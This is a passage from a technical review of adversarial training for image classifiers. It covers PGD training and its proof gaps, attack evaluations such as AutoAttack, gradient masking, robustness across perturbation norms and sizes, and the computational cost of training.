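Mądry and colleagues also claimed that the gradient at any worst-case change to the input gives a step that lowers the worst-case loss φ, even if several changes are equally bad. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives the counterexample g = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training lowers θ and the worst-case loss rises, whatever the step size. The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises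 the worst-case loss, then assumes that a step in the opposite direction lowers it, which need not hold where the function has a kink.

In that example θ = 0 was already the best value, so no step could have helped. But the same thing can happen when a better step exists. Suppose that two attacks on an image, P and Q, give these losses, where a and b are weights that both start at 0:

P: 1 + a + 2b
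Q: 1 + a − 2b

If PGD returns P, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss under P falls to 0.5, but the loss under Q rises to 1.3. Lowering only a would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the flaw to this reliance on a single adversarial example.

Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near ties cause the same problem unless the step is tiny. If the loss under Q had started at 0.99, any learning rate above about 0.003 would still have raised the worst-case loss. Near ties seem to be common, since Cevher shows that attacks on one image from different starting points end at points that are far apart but have similar losses.

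The example also suggests why the flaw may do little harm. The next attack would find Q, and a step against Q's gradient would move the weights to (−0.2, 0), where both losses are 0.8. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected way to compute the step, which gave faster early gains on CIFAR-10. But PGD training still worked better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

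Mądry and colleagues did acknowledge two other gaps between the theorem and real networks:

- The gradient is not continuous, because ReLU units and max-pooling layers (which keep the largest of several neighbouring values) have kinks. They argue that training will in practice never land exactly on one.
- PGD finds local maxima, which need not be the global one. They apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This shows that the step lowers the worst loss in that region, but not in the rest of the allowed range.

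*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) later proved that, under certain assumptions, a version of adversarial training converges if the attack gets close enough to a maximum of the loss.

Instead of a proof, Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets. This is weak evidence by itself, because they used PGD to measure the loss, which would also have fallen if training had only made PGD worse at finding damaging changes to the images. The case for the method therefore depends on how close PGD comes to finding the worst allowed change.

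### Restarting the attack 100,000 times

Mądry and colleagues attacked five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally trained and PGD-trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

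The attacks ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So each image has many separate local maxima with similar loss. Researchers commonly believe that training behaves similarly, with different runs ending at different weights but about the same loss.

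Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

The conjecture does not cover attackers who search without gradients, though Mądry and colleagues expected these attackers to be weaker because they have less information. They also acknowledged that the restart study could not rule out isolated higher maxima. Random sampling covers very little of a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose that PGD reaches a higher maximum only if it starts in a particular half of the range for each of 20 pixels. About one in a million starting points meets this condition, so 100,000 random starts would include one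 only about 9% of the time.

A loss that has stopped rising may not be near its maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum and various fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps on the 2017 networks. The loss tended to level off below the values reached by APGD, which adapts its step size.

*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the restart study on two images with a different attack. This interval attack computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current point, follows the slope of those bounds to a promising area, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. Plain PGD failed from all 100,000 starting points on both images, with final losses as tightly clustered as in the original study, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000.

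Wang and colleagues picked those images from the ones on which only their attack worked, so the result does not show how common such cases are. The attack also uses more than the gradient of the loss, which arguably puts it outside the conjecture. Still, the result shows that losses can cluster tightly even when PGD has not found the worst case. The attack's last stage was ordinary PGD, so the random restarts failed because they lacked a good starting point.

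Restarts can also fail because of the loss function. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give an example with one pixel and three classes. Brightening the pixel brings one wrong class's score close to the true class's but never above it, while darkening the pixel gives the other wrong class the highest score. An attack that raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores higher will brighten the pixel from half of the starting points and fail, so with two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time. Their attack, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn and always succeeds in this example.

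### Settings and results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a further layer of 1,024 units. The training attack took 40 steps of 0.01, with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. The attack took 7 steps of 2, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They attacked each image from only one starting point per pass through the data, because the next pass would use a new one.

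The PGD-trained MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training. FGSM reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4% and the PGD-trained network's to 95.6%. The strongest attack in the paper, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 89.3%. No transferred attack reduced its accuracy below 95.4%.

The first layer of the MNIST network partly explains its robustness. Only 3 of its 32 filters had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Together with the ReLU, such a filter subtracts a threshold from every pixel and sets negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a black background pixel gives zero even after an attack has raised it to 0.3, while a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 still gives a positive value. Thresholding works here because most MNIST pixels are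 close to black or white, so its success is weak evidence about robustness on photographs. It also protects only up to a certain attack size, which is consistent with the sharp drop in accuracy just above ε = 0.3.

The network learned these thresholds on its own. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

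On CIFAR-10, they compared three kinds of training on both networks:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
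| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks showed the pattern of label leaking and misclassified every PGD image. The attack worked even without access to their weights. When Mądry and colleagues computed 7-step PGD images on a separately trained copy of the wide FGSM-trained network, the original classified none of them correctly. In the same test, the wide PGD-trained network classified 64.2% of images correctly.

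Networks trained with PGD were much less accurate under FGSM attack than those trained with FGSM, but their accuracy fell only moderately as the attack grew stronger. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points in the wide network and 13.3 in the narrow one. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant, "but still far from satisfactory", and thought that larger networks would improve it.

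### Network size

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. Size mattered more on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled the layer sizes. Small networks that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave the same answer to every image when trained with PGD.

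PGD training can make a small network ignore its input, because training minimizes the worst-case loss in the min-max formula. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% on every image has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network that classifies clean digits well but gives the true class only 1% under attack has a worst-case loss of 4.6, so it scores worse than the constant network. PGD training can produce something other than constant predictions only if the network is large enough to get its loss under attack below 2.3.

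Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why robust networks need to be larger. A simple boundary may separate the training images of two classes, but a robust boundary also has to avoid the box of allowed changes around each image, which can force it into a much more complicated shape. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples kept falling as the networks grew. Even with ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks somewhat better, especially at small ε.

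### Later attacks

The group also held a public contest, described in *MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They published their training code but kept one network's weights secret, and invited others to submit attacked test images. The best of these transferred attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. In October 2017 they released the weights and started a list of white-box attacks. PGD from 50 starting points reduced accuracy to 89.62%, and by the time they closed the contest in May 2022, the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%, a difference of 162 digits out of 10,000.

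Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the networks that the group released for MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Robust accuracy previously reported | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD, loss aimed at each wrong class | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 88.56% | 53.10% |
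| All four (AutoAttack) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The table offers evidence on whether PGD training causes gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues believed that it does not. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argued that it does, citing a network trained on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. On CIFAR-10, the three gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy far more than Square Attack, which does not use gradients, so the gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples. On MNIST, Square Attack was the most effective, which suggests some masking. The thresholds in the first layer may be responsible, since a pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero even if brightening it past the threshold would change the output.

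The masking on MNIST must be mild, though, because Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%, almost the same as with AutoAttack. So the conjecture was close to right about average accuracy for these two networks, because better attacks lowered the reported figures by less than two points on MNIST and by three on CIFAR-10.

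It did worse on two fully connected MNIST networks that Wang and colleagues had trained with PGD. With equal computing time, the interval attack raised the error rate from 39.2% to 56.2% on one and from 34.4% to 44.4% on the other. Training on interval attacks instead is hardly practical, because a small network needed about 15.5 hours to reach 80% estimated robust accuracy, 47 times as long as with PGD.

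The CIFAR-10 result has also proved repeatable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and measured 85.35% clean accuracy and 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using a running average of the weights from training raised robust accuracy to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy to 82.36%. The best networks on RobustBench, which are larger and use more training data, have passed 70% robust accuracy.

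### Why the defence lasted

Most defences of the period failed when tested independently. Of the nine that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, PGD training was one of two that did not rely on built-in gradient masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The other, the cascade training of Na and colleagues, kept 15% accuracy under attacks about half as large.

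Several later defences were reported to be more robust but turned out to be less so. Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering method fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64% under AutoAttack. Two others fell from 66.9% to 26.93% and from 68.7% to 36.45%. The most robust CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested were all variations on PGD training.

One likely reason is that PGD training adds nothing to the network to obstruct an attacker, such as a preprocessing step or random noise. Another is that the training attack resembles the attacks that testers use. It is much harder for a PGD-trained network to lower its training loss by masking gradients, as FGSM-trained networks do, because the training attack starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step. Mądry and colleagues had also run the standard checks for masked gradients and reported only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, which left less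 room for later attacks to lower the figure.

PGD training does not provide the "guaranteed robustness" that Mądry and colleagues described, because the min-max formula gives a guarantee only if the inner maximum is exact, and PGD finds only a lower bound on it. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests came from a method designed to allow proofs of robustness. It kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its developers had proved that no attack at ε = 0.3 could bring it below 93.32%. The 88.00% figure for the 2017 network is only the lowest accuracy that any attack in the contest produced.

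## Robustness at other attack sizes and under other kinds of perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016 that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, though they gave no figures. Their remedy was to draw a separate ε for each training image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16. (Sizes here are on the 0-to-255 scale unless the text says otherwise.) About 72% of the attacked images therefore got an ε below 8, and only 9% got one above 12.

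Mądry and colleagues also trained with a fixed ε, but they used PGD, and their networks behaved differently. They trained networks at ε = 0.3 on MNIST (on the 0-to-1 scale) and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, then tested them against attacks of different sizes. Accuracy at every smaller attack size was at least as high as at the training size. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above ε = 0.3.

### Why single-step training can miss smaller attacks

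A larger ε also allows every smaller change, so if a change of size 4 can fool a network, that network is not robust at ε = 16, even if it does well against FGSM at that ε. The networks trained with a fixed ε in 2016 had therefore learned to resist single steps of one particular length, which is much weaker than being robust at that ε.

Single-step training makes this possible because it moves every attacked image the full distance ε from the original and never computes the loss at points in between. In the one-pixel network from the discussion of label leaking, for example, FGSM with ε = 8 raised the score of a correctly classified image from 1 to 9, but FGSM with ε = 3 would lower it to −1.16, a mistake that training only at ε = 8 would never reveal.

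Drawing ε at random places training images all along that line, so the mistake at ε = 3 would increase the loss. Training still covers only one direction per image, which helps explain why the main 2016 network was robust to single-step attacks of every size but not to iterated attacks.

PGD training lowers the worst loss in the whole box of allowed changes. This box contains the box for every smaller ε, so the training also covers smaller attacks, provided that PGD comes close to finding the worst change.

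Random attack sizes can still help multi-step training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, drew ε uniformly between zero and a maximum for their 10-step attacks and report that this improved accuracy under smaller distortions. A network trained at a large ε is rarely the best at a small ε. On CIFAR-10, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, found that, compared with a network trained at ε = 8, one trained at ε = 2 did better under small attacks and worse under large ones.

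### The price of a larger training ε

If training covers every smaller attack size, it makes sense to train at a very large one. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) doubled the usual CIFAR-10 size with several training methods. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Friendly adversarial training stops each attack soon after it succeeds, and lets attacks run longer as training goes on. The last column uses GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient-based attack.

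| Training method | Training ε | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | GAMA-PGD, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 16 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| Friendly | 8 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Friendly | 16 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

Doubling ε from 8 to 16 in PGD training raised accuracy against ε = 16 attacks by 11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. It also slightly lowered accuracy against ε = 8 attacks, even though the larger perturbation range includes the smaller one. With TRADES, the same change lowered accuracy even against ε = 16 attacks.

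Training can also fail. Small networks may learn to predict the same class for every image, as Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that at large ε the training loss did not decrease, and that changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Training did work when it started from the weights of a network already trained at a smaller ε. Weights trained at ε = 0.3 allowed training at 0.4 on MNIST, and weights trained at ε = 8 allowed training at 32 on CIFAR-10. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help.

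A more basic problem is that a large enough perturbation changes what the image shows. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack with ε = 16, yet adversarial training still teaches the network to label it "frog". At ε = 32, a person would classify many attacked CIFAR-10 images differently. Keeping the original label on such an image is also a mistake, although a robustness test counts it as a success. The attack size at which this happens depends on the image. In Addepalli and colleagues' examples, low-contrast images came to look like another class at sizes that left high-contrast images recognisable.

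### A different ε for each image

Balaji and colleagues argue that even ε = 8 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. They show a bird that an attack of that size can turn into something like a deer. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that in many standard datasets, images of different classes lie further apart than the ε used in attacks. Both claims can be true, because the deer-like picture near the bird need not be in the dataset. But the survey's point means that a classifier could fit all the available images at a fixed ε, so overlap between classes cannot be the only reason for lost accuracy.

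Balaji and colleagues' method starts with about ten passes at a uniform ε on CIFAR-10, and then adjusts the ε of each image separately:

1. Attack the image with PGD at slightly more than its current ε. If the network still classifies it correctly, raise the ε.
2. Otherwise, attack at the current ε. If the network withstands that, keep the ε, and if not, lower it.
3. Average the result with the image's previous ε, so that it changes gradually.
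4. Train on the image attacked at its new ε, or on the clean image if the network misclassifies even that.

On CIFAR-10, training with an adaptive ε raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD from 42.4% to 41.2%. A wider network improved on both measures. Training at a smaller fixed ε would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed ε from 1 to 8 for comparison. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these.

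On ImageNet, they compared the method with training at a fixed ε of 16. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong class.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed ε = 16 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate ε for each image | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

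The fixed-ε network's accuracy barely fell between clean images and ε = 4, but it was only 51% on clean images. The adaptive network was more accurate up to ε = 8 and less accurate from ε = 12. This comparison is less informative than the one on CIFAR-10, because a network trained at a fixed ε of 8 might have shown much the same trade-off.

These results also predate AutoAttack. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), a related method that sets each image's ε to the smallest change that fools the network did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. So the gain in clean accuracy is better established than any gain in robustness.

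### Raising ε during training

Addepalli and colleagues instead keep ε at 4 for the first quarter of training and then raise it steadily to 16. Up to ε = 12, their method is much like TRADES. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of batch. In one, the attack's objective includes a penalty for changing how the image looks, as measured by a neural network, and the classifier is trained to keep its prediction the same. In the other, the attack has no such penalty, and the classifier's prediction can shift part of the way towards its prediction for an even larger perturbation.

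AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. On a large CIFAR-10 network, AWP and the new method both had a clean accuracy of about 85.3%. Under AutoAttack, AWP's accuracy was 56.2% at ε = 8 and 23.1% at ε = 16, while the new method's was 58.0% and 26.6%. On a ResNet-18, the new method's gains over AWP were 1.0 point at ε = 8 and 2.8 points at ε = 16.

When the researchers removed both special treatments for large attacks, the ResNet-18 still had 77.2% clean accuracy and 24.9% accuracy under GAMA-PGD at ε = 16. AWP at a fixed ε of 16 had 71.6% and 15.9%, respectively. So the rising schedule and other changes, such as weight averaging and stronger data augmentation, account for most of the improvement over fixed training at ε = 16. Adding the special treatments raised clean accuracy to 80.2% but lowered accuracy at ε = 16 to 22.7%.

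### Limits on the whole image

The max norm limits each pixel value separately. Two other common limits apply to the perturbation as a whole:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ ε
L1 norm: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Typical perturbation limits for CIFAR-10, on the 0-to-1 scale, are 0.03 for the max norm, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Each limit allows changes that the others forbid. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an L2 norm of 1.66 and an L1 norm of 92, far above the L2 and L1 limits. An L2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, and an L1 attacker may switch twelve values from 0 to 1, both of which exceed the max-norm limit.

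The argument for smaller boxes therefore does not apply here, and robustness carries over only partly. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a separate CIFAR-10 network with PGD under each limit and tested each network under all three limits. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack failed on it.

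| Training attack | Clean | Max norm, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Max-norm training gave nearly as much L2 robustness as L2 training did, but little protection from L1 attacks. The L1-trained network resisted PGD under the L1 limit reasonably well but failed against attacks that use no gradients, a sign of gradient masking.

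On MNIST, gradient masking had already made a network trained against max-norm attacks look more robust to L2 attacks than it was. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network kept good accuracy even at an L2 size of 4.5, where the attacked digits could confuse a person, but they had tested it with PGD, which relies on gradients. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained the same kind of network and added attacks that don't use gradients. Its accuracy was 11.3% at an L2 size of 2.

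The thresholds in the network's first layer made it appear robust to L2 and L1 attacks, when it was robust only to max-norm attacks. An L2 or L1 attack can lift a black pixel over its threshold by concentrating its changes on a few pixels, which a max-norm attack with ε = 0.3 cannot do. PGD misses these changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold.

### Why robustness to one kind can exclude another

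Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple statistical task, no classifier can resist both max-norm and L1 attacks. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that adds up the weak features instead is right about 98% of the time, because their sum averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100.

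A max-norm attack of size 0.04 reverses the sign of every weak feature's average and barely affects the strong feature. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

No classifier can do well against both attacks. Suppose one attack shifts all the weak features of inputs labeled +1 down by 0.04, and the other flips the strong feature of inputs labeled −1. In both groups, the strong feature is now +1 for 95% of the inputs and the weak features average −0.02. The groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels exchanged. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, the rate for random guessing.

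Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for max-norm attacks and small rotations or shifts, which hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. They note that real data are far more complicated, so the proofs do not show that such trade-offs are unavoidable in practice.

### Training against several kinds at once

The experiments tested two ways of training on several kinds of attack. The "max" strategy attacks each image in every way and trains on the version with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the versions. The rotation-and-shift attack tried all combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy when the attacker may choose the more damaging of two kinds of attack for each image. The "no trade-off" column gives the accuracy one network would have if it matched the specialised network for each kind and failed on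 as few different images as possible. The last column lets the attacker mix the two kinds, for instance by combining a rotation of half the allowed angle with a max-norm perturbation of half the allowed size. The max-norm limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attacks | Max-norm training only | "Max" strategy | No trade-off | "Max" strategy, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
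| MNIST, max norm and rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm and rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm and L1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |

Training on both kinds of perturbation recovered most of the missing robustness but fell 5 to 8 points short of the ideal. Mixing rotations with max-norm changes did much more damage than either alone. Mixing two norms added little, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's proof that, for linear classifiers, the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage from its parts and so cannot exceed the larger of the two.

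Training against all three norms at once worked less well on MNIST. PGD training again produced thresholds, which stopped max-norm attacks but masked the gradients for L1 and L2 attacks. Accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included gradient-free attacks. Multi-step training can therefore also lower its loss by masking gradients. The network trained only on max-norm attacks had a lower loss on L1 and L2 gradient attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, although it was much less robust to L1 and L2 perturbations.

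Maini and colleagues thought that running a separate attack for each norm was part of the problem. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation in steps. At each step it computes one candidate move for each norm, projects it onto that norm's limit, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. The CIFAR-10 limits are the same as before, and the last column is for MNIST.

| Training | Clean | Max norm | L2 | L1 | All three | All three, MNIST |
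|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

The new method performed best overall on both datasets, while the ranking of the simpler strategies differed between the two. It was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% accuracy under four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, while only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% accuracy.

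On CIFAR-10, the network lost less than 3 points of max-norm robustness compared with a specialised one, and was slightly more robust to L2 attacks than the L2-trained network. At these sizes, the trade-off between norms looks much milder than in the statistical task. On MNIST, the trade-off remained severe, with max-norm accuracy falling from 90.3% to 62.7%.

Later work mostly varies how training chooses among attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing network as the usual practice. One method picks an attack type at random for each update, and another favours the types that the network currently resists least. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on statistics of the network's weights to an earlier multi-norm method, and reports the best accuracy so far under all three norms on CIFAR-10, at two sets of perturbation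 limits. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still falls when the attacker may use several norms, but that more training images help, as they do with a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes starting with max-norm attacks and adding L2, L1, spatial and other attacks in stages.

### Attacks that training did not anticipate

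All of these methods require knowing the kinds of attack in advance. To study unforeseen attacks, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each network against one kind of attack at one maximum size, then tested it on 32 attacks of five kinds. Training against strong elastic attacks, which warp the picture by moving its pixels smoothly, raised accuracy under those attacks and lowered it under all the others. Compared with max-norm training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under max-norm attacks and higher accuracy under all other kinds.

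Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for unforeseen adversaries with six kinds of attack that developers are not supposed to train on: L1 changes, elastic deformation, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, artificial fog, artificial snow, and patches of striped noise. An optimiser sets the details of each attack, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to cause as much error as possible.

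For each kind of attack, the score is the sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved at those sizes by training against that kind. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained against the attack. The table gives the score for max-norm attacks and the average score over the six unforeseen kinds. L2 sizes look large because they measure the change across the whole image. A size of 2,400 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 per pixel value.

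| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Max-norm score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Max norm, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Max norm, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Max norm, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Max norm, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Max norm, ε = 8, and L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training. The best max-norm networks scored three times as high against these unforeseen attacks as an ordinary network. But beyond ε = 8, training with larger perturbations lowered the unforeseen score, while the max-norm score kept rising until ε = 16. A developer who tested only with max-norm attacks would therefore have picked a network that was less robust to unforeseen attacks.

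Adding max-norm attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the score on unforeseen attacks by 0.1. Even the L2-trained networks gained only about half the robustness that training against each attack would have given, and they hardly improved against fog.

Some methods that don't use adversarial examples also improved robustness. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. These networks had trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, so their clean accuracy can't be compared with the table's figures. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than those from adversarial training, but neither method lowered clean accuracy.

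## The computing cost of PGD training and attempts to reduce it

Training on a single multi-step attack is several times slower than ordinary training, and adding a second kind of attack roughly doubles the computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the number of attack steps.

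### Counting the passes

Ordinary training uses one forward pass per batch of images to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, to compute the gradient for the pixels. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, K for the attack and one for the weight update.

| Attack steps | Rounds per batch | Share of rounds spent on the attack |
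|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 | 0% |
| 1 (FGSM) | 2 | 50% |
| 7 (Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10) | 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 11 | 91% |
| 30 (Xie and colleagues on ImageNet) | 31 | 97% |

The steps of a PGD attack have to run in order because each starts from the result of the previous one. Extra GPUs therefore help only by processing different images in parallel.

Measured times sometimes match this count closely. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that one epoch (a pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10 took 13.1 seconds with one round per batch, 25.4 seconds with two and 104.9 seconds with eight. Two rounds took 1.9 times as long as one, and eight took 8.0 times as long as one.

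Other measurements show a smaller slowdown. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) needed 0.57 hours for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 2.34 hours with 10-step PGD, which is about 4 times as long rather than 11. One likely reason is that an attack step can skip the gradient for the weights. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply that ordinary training takes about 5.5 seconds per epoch and each attack step adds about 2.6 seconds. Loading the images also takes time that doesn't grow with K. Training time also depends on the code. You and Lee measured 0.58 hours for one single-step method and 0.86 for another, though both need two rounds.

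### ImageNet on 128 GPUs

Training Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD took about four days on one GPU. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the images are much larger.

In 2018, Xie and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with 30-step PGD, going through the 1.28 million images 110 times. Each time, an image needed 31 forward and backward passes, 30 to create the adversarial example and one to update the weights. That comes to about 4.4 billion passes, compared with 141 million for ordinary training of the same length. They used 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, each processing 32 images at a time, for a batch of 4,096. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 run used 6,656 GPU-hours, or about nine months on a single GPU.

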